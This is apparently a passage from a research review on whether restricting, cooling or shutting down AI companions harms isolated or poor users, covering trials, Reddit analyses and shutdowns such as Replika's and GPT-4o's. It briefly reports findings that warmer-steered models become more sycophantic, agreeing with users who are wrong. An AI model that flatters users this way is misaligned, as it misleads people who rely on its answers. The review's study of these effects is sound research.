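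Deng and colleagues followed people more closely, asking 102 adults with experience of role-play companions to chat every day for a week on a platform built for the study, and then to stop for a week. They grouped participants by their initial levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Nearly 44% fell into three vulnerable groups of only 12, 10 and 23 people. The study had no control group that did not chat.

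During conversations, average mood rose in every group, though not significantly in the group whose main problem was anxiety. Over the week, that group's mood declined, while mood in the other vulnerable groups varied from day to day without a significant trend. Depression scores fell over the week of chatting in the two loneliest groups and did not change significantly in the others. Some of this fall would probably have happened anyway, because people who score unusually high one day tend to score closer to average the next time.

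When the chats stopped, depression rose again in one of the two lonely groups, which had ten members. Deng and colleagues report this as significant (p = 0.040), but the test statistic they give, 1.05, would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.29, so the rise may be due to chance. If the rise was real, the companion may have been masking a decline that was already under way, as the researchers suspect, and a restriction would protect these users. But the companion may instead have been helping, and they felt worse without it, in which case a restriction would take away something that benefited them.

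Deng and colleagues used loneliness as one of the traits to form the groups, but they did not count anyone's friends, so the study does not test isolation. Moderation software flagged about 24% of exchanges in the healthy group, mostly for violence or harassment, compared with between 6% and 11% in the vulnerable groups. A strict filter on dark role-play would therefore interrupt healthy users most often.

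Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a broader explanation for such mixed results in *The AI Amplifier Effect*. They interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI, and concluded that the AI intensifies the user's existing emotional state. If that were generally true, contented people would gain and unhappy people would suffer, much as the rich-get-richer hypothesis predicts. But the lonely participants in Deng and colleagues' study became less depressed while they were chatting, which is hard to explain if AI only amplifies. Interviews can also give the impression of amplification when the AI had little effect, because people who were already recovering or getting worse would have continued to do so anyway.

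### Practice, or loss of practice

Companions might also cause social deskilling, which is the loss of social ability, or of the patience that relationships require, through lack of practice. In *Living with AI Companions*, Yutong Zhang and colleagues describe how this might happen. Someone who gets used to a chatbot that is always available and adapts to them may find friendship tiring, because friends are sometimes busy and want to talk about their own problems. They may then see their friends less.

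A few users describe something like this. One user interviewed by Deng and colleagues felt comforted during a chat, then realised that they would rather talk to the companion than to people, and felt bad about it. Another had exchanged increasingly hostile messages with a harsh character. The exchange stayed in their head, and they thought it made them blunter with people who crossed a line.

Other users, by contrast, say that companions gave them confidence or a place to practise. Both groups may be right about themselves, but none of these studies measured whether anyone's social skills improved or declined. Researchers could measure this by watching people talk with a stranger before and after several months of using a companion.

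It is also unclear who would be most at risk. A sociable person who chats to an AI every evening still gets practice with colleagues and family during the day. An isolated person may talk to nobody but the AI that day, so its behavior could shape their expectations more. But someone who already avoids people has less practice to lose, and practice with an AI may be better than none. Liu and colleagues worry that some lonely light users could gradually lose trust in people and come to resemble the more withdrawn users in their sample. They surveyed everyone only once, so they could not tell whether anyone had changed this way.

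### How far the evidence favours the rich-get-richer hypothesis

Qiyang Zhang, Renwen Zhang and Liu, in Singapore, argue that AI companions could deepen social inequality. They offer a framework rather than new data, so their argument adds no evidence that this is happening, but it can be compared with the studies of users.

AI companions could widen the gap between isolated and well-connected people only if they did isolated people more harm (or less good) per hour of use, or if isolated people used them more. *The Rise of AI Companions* found little sign of either. Folk and Dunn's results suggest that people who feel isolated use chatbots more, though people with few friends may not.

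In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companies seeking to maximise engagement can exploit lonely users by deepening their dependence, even when this makes them worse off. Their argument is theoretical and does not measure harm. If they are right, the effect of companions on isolated people depends partly on how developers design the products.

The observational studies support the rich-get-richer hypothesis less clearly than the headlines suggest, because they have not shown that isolated people fare worse than others from the same use. They show that people who use AI for companionship tend to be lonelier and less happy, and that some of this unhappiness predated their use. They also provide some evidence that heavy use makes people feel lonelier. The only direct test that used a count of close relationships found no difference for companionship, and its results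 for intensity of use leaned towards social compensation.

The studies are evidence against the most hopeful form of social compensation, in which a companion makes up for missing friends. *The Rise of AI Companions* found that the gap in well-being between people with large and small networks was no narrower among users who sought companionship than among other users. The study could still have missed a smaller benefit or harm to isolated people, because only about 130 participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and fewer still would have had almost nobody else to talk to.

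## What do trials that add, cool down or remove AI show?

Randomised trials assign people by chance to talk to a chatbot or not, which avoids the problem that lonely people seek out AI companions. The two groups should start out about equally lonely and with about as many friends, so any later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot.

Researchers have run trials that give people a chatbot, trials that vary how warm it is, and a trial that took AI away from people who already used it. Taking AI away resembles a ban, and varying its warmth resembles a restriction that changes its tone. Trials that give people a chatbot are a less direct guide to restrictions, because someone who has never had an AI companion has no relationship with one to lose.

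### Giving people a chatbot

The most encouraging results come from short experiments that Julian De Freitas and colleagues published with an analysis of app reviews. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. A companion also reduced loneliness over a week, and people tended to underestimate how much it helped.

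Longer trials suggest that this relief may not last. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another new student every day for two weeks, chat with a supportive bot called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling. But two weeks later, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but lead author Ruo-Ning Li suspects that students who chatted with Sam missed the chance to give something back.

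The researchers in this trial supplied the human texting partner, but someone whose companion app closes doesn't get one. For an isolated user, journaling may be the more realistic comparison, and Sam did better than journaling on mood and no worse on loneliness. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, notes that students have many opportunities to socialise and that AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

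*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested Replika against word games for 21 days. Replika made no significant difference to people's loneliness, social health or relationships, according to a summary of the trial in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. The researchers had asked people not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, which may have made their conversations shallower than those of users who confide in it.

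Both trials could have missed a small effect. With 183 people in two groups, or 296 in three, a trial can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.)

A much larger French trial did find a harmful effect. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while another group carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier and more depressed than the others, were less satisfied with their lives, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those assigned to talk to AI also spent less time with friends and family,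 though they found the conversations pleasant.

This is the strongest evidence so far that regular personal conversations with AI can make the average person lonelier, but participants knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings and meals. The researchers also had them talk about their feelings and concerns every day, whether or not anything was bothering them. The researchers' analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), had raised the possibility that such conversations would encourage rumination, or dwelling on problems without resolving them. People who turn to a chatbot only after a bad day may ruminate less.

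Fréget and colleagues also planned to test whether the effect differed between people who were more and less lonely at the start. If the expected 8,000 people completed the trial, it could probably detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation between these groups. They planned a similar comparison of single people and couples, but not of people with different incomes or numbers of friends. Their abstract describes the effects as consistently adverse across outcome categories, but those categories cover measures such as mood and meals, so this doesn't show whether lonelier people fared worse.

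*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The trial randomly varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether they discussed personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Neither the mode nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) had earlier reported that voice reduced loneliness more than text did at low to moderate levels of use, but the trial paper's revised abstract no longer reports this benefit.

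In that trial, people who used the chatbot more fared consistently worse. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. Everyone also used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it. Fang told AI Frontiers that future studies could include a group without AI and recruit people who were already severely lonely or depressed.

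A chatbot designed to improve well-being has produced better results. The Flourish app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks students how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests activities, such as giving someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster among students with the app. They also reported more positive emotion and a greater sense of belonging, but depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

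These gains were small, and the p-values for the main ones were all between 0.02 and 0.05, so some may be due to chance. Students on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing new, which may also have affected their answers. Two authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares in it.

The trial is still useful because Cachia and colleagues checked whether the app worked differently for different people. They found no significant differences by demographics or initial mental health after correcting for the number of comparisons. But with fewer than 500 students, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Students on the waiting list kept whatever support their colleges already offered, so we can learn little from the trial about underserved people.

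Loneliness fell even among students without the app, so studies without a comparison group call for caution. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot. Older adults are closer to the people Dunn had in mind, but the decline alone doesn't show that the chatbot caused it.

Cachia and colleagues suspect that Flourish reduced loneliness partly by encouraging students to connect with other people. Restricting every chatbot that discusses feelings would remove this encouragement too. Flourish aims to prevent distress rather than treat illness, so its results don't show what patients would lose if a restriction covered treatment chatbots such as Therabot.

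### Making a chatbot warmer or cooler

Kirk and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what happens when a developer makes a chatbot less relationship-seeking. Their method, called steering, works on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. They first collected thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one inviting a relationship and the other keeping its distance. They then trained a single list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations at one layer of the model made the inviting reply more likely, and subtracting it made the distant reply more likely:

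*steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector*

The multiplier λ set how strongly the model was steered. At λ = 1 the model was effusive, at 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was formal. The researchers used steering rather than instructions to be warm or cold because users can often talk a model out of such instructions. In tests that simulated users asking for a different manner, the steered models barely changed.

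In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned one of five strengths and either emotional topics or British politics to discuss. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions roughly a month later.

People rated the warm versions about 7 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. The gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cool ones. Warm versions also increased attachment. Their users were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and felt 10 points more understood.

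Attachment was highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. An AI that shows a lot of emotion or claims to have lived a human life may put people off in a similar way, though this is only a possible explanation. Garbled replies probably don't explain the drop, because a separate test with 297 people found that warmer versions remained coherent.

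Because of this peak, cooling a very effusive model from 1 to 0.5 might make people like it more and become more attached to it. The typical model released in 2025 was already close to the peak, at about 0.3. Cooling such a model substantially should reduce attachment, but a small change might have little effect.

People given cooler versions were less likely to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers read as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people given a warm version rather than a cool one, about one more showed this pattern. The coldest version, however, was linked to worse goodbyes, which people could choose to say to their AI at the end of the trial. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

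Using a warm version of the AI for a month was no better for people's emotional or social health than using a cool one. The estimated difference was zero standard deviations for emotional health (margin of error 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (plausible range −0.02 to 0.10). Warm versions did make people feel better during conversations, by about 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. People also felt less understood as the weeks went by, whichever version they used. A brief, shrinking lift in mood may not be enough to make someone less lonely or depressed.

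These results compare warm AI with cool AI, rather than using AI with not using it. However, Kirk and colleagues compared people who used AI for a month with people who had only one conversation. A month of emotional conversations brought no benefit to emotional health, while a month of political ones was associated with a small improvement. Participants were not randomly assigned to the studies, so this comparison is weaker.

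In the month-long trial, which assigned topics at random, people who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). Daily personal conversations also did harm in the French trial. Discussing personal problems every day may therefore matter more than the chatbot's tone, although Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of topic. If so, making chatbots less warm would leave much of the harm in place.

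Isolated people could still lose more than others when a chatbot becomes cooler. Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness and social connectedness before the trial and asked about income. Their main paper uses these data only as controls, not to test whether lonely people need warmth more, though the trial is probably large enough for a useful first test.

The trial also can't show how people react when a chatbot changes partway through a relationship. Everyone kept the same version throughout, so people who got a cool version had never known a warm one. A user whose companion turns formal after a year may react quite differently.

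Cooler models may also be more accurate. The five models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm made more factual errors, especially when the user expressed sadness. An earlier version of their paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting the training replies in a warmer style, with empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, but without changing the facts. If the rewriting followed these instructions, the errors probably came from learning the warmer style rather than from mistakes in the training replies.

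Steering a model to be warmer had a somewhat different effect. It apparently left most of the model's knowledge intact but made it more likely to go along with a user who was wrong. Kirk and colleagues found that, within the range used in the trial, scores on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities stayed within 2% to 5% of the original model's. But sycophancy on their tests rose with warmth, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5.

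Less sycophancy could particularly help people who turn to a chatbot when they are upset, which is when warm models made the most errors. But sad people aren't necessarily isolated, and these tests measured the models' answers rather than the effects on people who relied on them. Sycophancy may also affect users' relationships with other people. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which repeated exposure to sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with human interaction.

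Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also tested memory. They asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from an AI every day for five days. One version of the AI remembered earlier conversations, another knew people's survey answers, and a third had no personal information. People's sense of closeness to the AI depended more on repeated conversations than on whether it knew anything about them. One possible reason is that people thought warm versions were more personalised than cool ones even when the AI had no memory, as Kirk and colleagues found. Limiting memory may therefore do little to stop new users from becoming attached.

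### Taking AI away

A deactivation experiment randomly assigns existing users to go without a technology for a time. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one with 625 American ChatGPT users. Half were assigned to give up AI assistants for 14 days, and the other half for one day. A browser extension blocked AI sites and detected ChatGPT messages sent from any device. Among people in the 14-day group who finished the trial, about 81% fully complied.

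During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. This small difference would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. People in the 14-day group saw others in person more often and felt more supported, but their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

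Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, so some benefit seems to have lasted after people were free to use AI again. This doesn't show that the benefit grew, because the researchers calculated this figure and the earlier one differently, and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. The 14-day group also said they were still using AI less, but the account data that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

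This seems to be evidence against the idea that restricting AI makes people lonelier, but the trial removed much more than emotional support. About 84% of participants said productivity was their most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Relationships and personal reflection made up only about 3% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

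The benefit may have come from losing AI help with everyday tasks. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking an AI. In the written answers about their social lives, about 8% explicitly described turning to people in this way, and 19% described seeking more interaction in general. An exploratory analysis by Zhao and colleagues also suggested that more time spent socialising, and greater satisfaction with it, explained part of the fall in loneliness.

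A limit on emotionally supportive AI would not have the same effect. If ChatGPT became more formal or refused to act as a romantic partner, it would still provide recipes, so users would have no new reason to ask their relatives. An isolated user might also have nobody to ask. But someone with very little human contact might gain more than others from one extra conversation with a neighbour.

The selection of participants also limits what the trial can show. The researchers screened 7,900 people and accepted only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded people who valued it more than that. A widower who talks to a companion every night might refuse $40, and so might a programmer who needs AI for work. If the people who refused would have suffered most without AI, the trial makes removing it look better than it would be across all users.

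This selection may work differently for poor people. Someone short of money might accept $40 even if they rely heavily on AI, while a richer person who relies on it just as much might refuse. Whether someone accepts the payment is therefore an unreliable measure of how much they need emotional support, which complicates any comparison by income.

More people dropped out of the one-day group than the 14-day group (26% against 14%), perhaps because their bonus for giving up AI was less than $6, compared with $80 for the 14-day group. If the people who left were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit of giving up AI would look too large. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropouts. OpenAI helped fund the trial but had no role in its design or analysis.

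In the main paper, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on how long people used AI each day or on the age of their ChatGPT account. Daily use made no difference. Loneliness fell more among people with older accounts, perhaps because AI had become a bigger part of their routines. If so, trials that give AI to new users may understate its long-term effects. But people who signed up for ChatGPT early may differ from later users in other ways.

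Neither measure shows how isolated someone is. Average loneliness would still have fallen by 0.10 standard deviations if, without AI, an isolated tenth of participants had become 0.3 standard deviations lonelier and everyone else about 0.14 less lonely.

The researchers measured social support before the trial, using questions based on a scale of people's social networks, so they could compare isolated participants with others. But if 15% of participants had no close friends, as in the survey by Ueda and colleagues, each group would include only about 47 such people, too few to reliably detect a change smaller than about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. To study isolated people properly, researchers would need to recruit many more of them, including people who use AI mainly for company.

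No trial has reported in its main results whether people with few relationships fare differently from others when they gain or lose AI:

| Trial | Who was studied | What changed | Were isolated or poor people analysed separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Consumers in short experiments | Talked to an AI companion; loneliness fell | Not in the main results |
| UBC Psychology | 296 new students | Chatted with a bot, texted a peer or kept a journal for two weeks; only peer texting reduced loneliness | Not in the main results |
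| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 people | Used Replika or played word games for 21 days; no overall effect on loneliness | Not in the main results |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | Had daily personal conversations with AI for 28 days; loneliness rose | Planned by initial loneliness and relationship status, not income |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people | Used different voices and topics for four weeks; no significant effects | Not in the main results |
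| Cachia and colleagues | 486 US students | Used a well-being app for six weeks; loneliness fell slightly faster | No significant differences by demographics or initial mental health |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, plus 1,506 with one conversation | Used warmer or cooler AI for four weeks; attachment changed, but emotional and social health did not | Not in the main paper; income and initial scores were controls |
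| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people | Used AI with or without personal information for five days; closeness depended more on repeated use | Not in the main results |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users | Gave up AI for 14 days or one; loneliness fell slightly | Not in the main paper, which tested account age and daily use |

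## What happened when companion apps changed their rules or closed?

Companies have repeatedly taken AI companions away from people who had confided in them for months, sometimes to protect users and sometimes because the company ran out of money. None of these trials did that. Researchers have studied the effects mainly by reading what users wrote online, so they can rarely tell how isolated or poor those users were.

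### Replika removes erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play in every country, so adults outside Italy also lost it because of a risk to minors. Companions that had flirted with users now replied "let's change the subject".

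*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Before the app removed erotic role-play, positive and negative posts were about equally common. Afterwards, users wrote about 141 negative posts a day and 60 positive ones. The paper found no such shift at the same time of year in 2022 or around a later Replika update, so the removal probably caused it.

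The researchers also found that posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 in the 33 days before the change to 63 in the 26 days after it, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Posts mentioning refunds rose much more, from 3 to 321. Many users were evidently angry as customers, whether or not they were also grieving. The researchers then read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health problems. Only 34 explicitly mentioned such problems, though 32 of those blamed changes to the user's Replika.

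The researchers report that the negativity lasted nearly a month, but their data ended on 28 February, so they could not see when it faded. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore their original companions.

Some of the people affected were probably isolated. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work describing typical Replika users as having few offline friends, living in small towns or going through hard times. They also surveyed 101 users from a Replika forum on Reddit, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. But people who answer surveys on such a forum are likely to be unusually devoted to the app, and the researchers did not test whether users with fewer friends reacted worse to the change.

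Evidence about neurodivergent users comes mostly from individual accounts. Anna Hollis's ethnographic study of autistic loneliness, which Do and colleagues cite, describes a woman whose Replika changed its way of speaking, its gender and its memories after an update. She grieved but tried not to cry in front of her husband, and she kept paying for the app because she could not bring herself to delete the companion. Although she was not isolated in the usual sense, stigma made it hard for her to turn to her husband.

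De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment, because posts alone cannot prove that a colder companion causes grief. They asked 320 people who used companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold and rejected them rated their mourning at 51 points out of 100 on average, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. If the company also offered to bring back the original companion, mourning after the cold update fell only to 39. But the participants only imagined these losses, and people may be poor at predicting how they would feel.

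### Soulmate closes

Soulmate shut down in September 2023 after giving its users about a week's notice and no practical help with the transition. The communication researcher Jaime Banks collected written accounts from 58 users around the time of the shutdown. Most described a complicated loss, often as a metaphorical or literal death.

How people coped depended partly on what they thought their companion was. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that some of Banks's participants thought the companion could be moved, and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Others believed it existed only within Soulmate, and grieved as if it had died. Letting users export their conversations would help the first group more than the second.

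Users who answer questions about a shutdown are probably among those who cared most about the app. So Banks's study is good evidence that some people grieve, but it cannot show what share of Soulmate's users did, or whether isolated users grieved longer.

### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

A change can feel like a loss even when the new product is better. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language expected to mourn slightly more than people whose companion stayed the same (21 points against 14). When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model, but some users described it as cold.

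OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so many people had used it without paying. Anyone who relied on it and could not afford a subscription lost it about six months before subscribers did. This is the clearest case in which the burden of a restriction depended on what users could afford, although researchers have not measured how many poor users it affected or how they fared.

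OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that four days later the company withdrew a version offered to software developers. Technically skilled users therefore lost one way to keep talking to something close to the model they knew.

Lai studied the first withdrawal through 1,482 English-language posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. About 6% did both. One user regretted not getting to say goodbye. Others said the model had helped them with anxiety or depression, but their posts do not show whether they could also have seen a therapist.

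Lai then examined whether posts about losing a choice expressed a particular kind of anger. Just over half of the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced", also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. Those 31 posts were no more likely than the others to express grief or betrayal. Giving people a choice might therefore ease protest more than grief. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, because recovering a particular companion matters more to a grieving user than a general right to choose models.

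These posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu's study is larger, with 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and covers both withdrawals. Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o wrote about the relationship they had built over time, and many also argued that the replacement was inadequate. Collecting more posts doesn't fix the sampling problem, because searching for #keep4o still finds mainly campaigners.

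Outside the campaign, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that coping with model updates and loss was one of six main themes in a Reddit community for people in relationships with AI. For some members, adjusting to the developer's changes had become an ordinary part of having an AI partner.

### Character.AI bars teenagers, then goes bankrupt

Character.AI gave teenagers several weeks' warning before barring them from open-ended chats in late November 2025, so the change was less abrupt than Replika's. Some users still found losing access highly distressing, according to Do and colleagues. They cite *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which examines how people in several online communities experienced the loss or alteration of AI companions.

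Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people's reactions depended on who or what they thought was responsible, whether the change seemed final, how much control they felt they had, and how human the companion seemed. A teenager might accept a ban more easily if it ends at 18, but may also feel singled out. Nobody has reliably measured how the barred teenagers fared afterwards or how many had friends to turn to.

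Character.AI itself then filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Families whose teenagers had harmed themselves or died by suicide had already sued the company, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties and warned that it would wind down the platform if nobody offered to keep it running. It told users how to export their data and where to find support.

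On 2 December, Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for its consumer app, brand and AI models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the sale covers 21 million user accounts. The company puts the bid at over $32 million, including non-cash items. As of early December, the sale still needed court approval, with a hearing planned for 7 and 8 December and completion expected around the end of the month.

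The sale of Character.ai would affect adults and teenagers differently. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), existing users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the company will not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18. A teenager who hoped to resume an old conversation at 18 may find that it no longer exists. Adults will keep their conversations but lose some privacy, because a new owner will hold everything they confided. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia sought nine conditions on the use of this data, none of which appeared in the draft contract.

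If the sale fails and no other buyer completes a purchase, adults could lose a service that regulators mainly wanted to make safer for children. But the company also named difficulties other than legal pressure, so a closure would not be entirely a result of protecting teenagers.

The shutdown of Moxie, a companion robot for children aged five to ten, offers better evidence about neurodivergent children, who were among its intended users. Its maker, Embodied, closed after a funding round collapsed. Do and colleagues summarise a case study by Bengisu Cagiltay and colleagues, which found that the sudden end placed substantial emotional and technical burdens on families. Embodied released software called OpenMoxie to preserve the robot's basic functions, but it only helped if someone in the family could get it working.

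### Comparing thirty events

These cases differed in their users, timing and publicity, so it is hard to tell which features of a change made it harmful. Do and colleagues tried to find out by comparing many changes. They searched Google Play for chatbots that people could use for companionship, kept the 79 apps with at least a million downloads, and looked for news of changes to them. In a separate search, they found services that had already shut down.

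This produced a list of 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026, 15 of which happened for safety or regulatory reasons. Those 15 include Replika's removal of erotic role-play and Character.AI's limits on minors, but also the removal of characters after copyright claims and changes that app stores demanded.

The researchers then coded four risk factors for each event as either high or low:

- **Relational discontinuity** was high if the change removed or severely limited something users needed to continue the relationship, as 22 of the 30 events did.
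- **Population vulnerability** was high if the change directly affected a group such as children or people with mental health conditions, as nine events did.
- **Communication deficit** was high if the company did not adequately explain the change beforehand, as in 20 events.
- **Transition-support deficit** was high if the company gave no practical help, as in 22 events. Help could mean conversation export, temporary access to the old model, a refund, a farewell interaction or mental health resources, but not just an apology.

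Only 19 events had a clear starting date and enough activity on Reddit to analyse. For these, Do and colleagues collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after. They used software to check each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. They also measured the intensity and positivity of any grief-related language.

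They next estimated what the forums would have looked like without the event. For each measure, their model had roughly this form:

*expected level = usual level + existing trend + changes in control forums + jump at the event + change in trend afterwards*

The control forums were about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant. If anxiety rose in all of them on the same day, the model would attribute less of the rise to the companion app. The researchers analysed the 19 events together and let the size of each jump depend on the four risk factors:

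*jump for one event = average jump + adjustments for its four risk factors + variation specific to that event*

The main results are changes in odds. For example, if 2% of posts contained suicidal expression before an event, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%.

| What changed at the start of an event | Estimated change in odds | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, average event | +10.1% | +0.3% to +21% |
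| Suicidal expression, average event | +11.5% | −1% to +25% |
| Stress, average event | +5.8% | +0.2% to +12% |
| Suicidal expression, high versus low relational discontinuity | +45.6% | +10% to +91% |
| Loneliness, high versus low relational discontinuity | +35.2% | +3% to +77% |
| Loneliness, without versus with transition support | +49.2% | +7% to +108% |

The 45.6% figure is how much more the odds of suicidal expression changed when a company disrupted a relationship than in events with low relational discontinuity. It is not the rise in suicidal expression when a relationship was disrupted. If the 19 events had the same mix as the full 30, the model's figures would imply a rise of about 23% in events that disrupted a relationship and a fall of about 15% in those with low relational discontinuity.

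That fall doesn't necessarily mean that anyone felt better. The researchers measured the share of posts containing suicidal expression, which would shrink if people posted more ordinary complaints, even if the number of suicidal posts stayed the same. On the Replika forums, for example, the share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose fivefold after the change, but the number of such posts per day rose about twentyfold because people were posting so much more.

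The ranges are wide because 19 events are too few to separate four risk factors precisely. The researchers kept results whose direction they considered reliable enough, so they included the average rise in suicidal expression even though its range includes zero. The larger differences for relational discontinuity and transition support are more certain, but their true size could be anywhere from small to very large.

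The choice of events may also exaggerate the harm. Unless a change cut off access altogether, the researchers included it only if it drew a documented negative reaction. They would have left out a change that made a chatbot less warm without upsetting anyone. The study's average therefore reflects disruptive changes, and a typical restriction may do less harm.

No one diagnosed the people who wrote the posts. The classifiers were trained on words and short phrases from forums, including one for people considering suicide. A user who wrote that a company had "killed" a companion might use some of the same language without being suicidal. The classifiers were about 90% accurate in earlier tests, but those tests did not involve people mourning a chatbot.

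Grief language was more intense after events with high relational discontinuity, but also more positive. Affectionate memories may partly explain this. After Replika's change, De Freitas and colleagues found that posts classified as joyful also became more common, and many were jokes, declarations of loyalty or nostalgic stories about the old companion.

Do and colleagues found no reliable sign that changes aimed at vulnerable groups caused a larger reaction. This is little evidence about isolated or poor users, because the measure of vulnerability didn't include isolation or income. Even for children, the test was weak, because few events scored high on vulnerability and the forums mixed posts from affected users with posts from others. When Character.AI restricted minors' access, for example, their distress could have been hard to detect among posts from adults whose access had not changed.

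### Warning people and helping them through the change

The result for transition support is encouraging for developers, because a company can offer an export tool even when a law requires it to end a service. But companies were not randomly assigned to provide this support, so the study cannot show that an export tool alone would reduce loneliness. A company that plans ahead may offer an export tool, choose a less painful change and answer questions patiently, and any of these could reduce loneliness.

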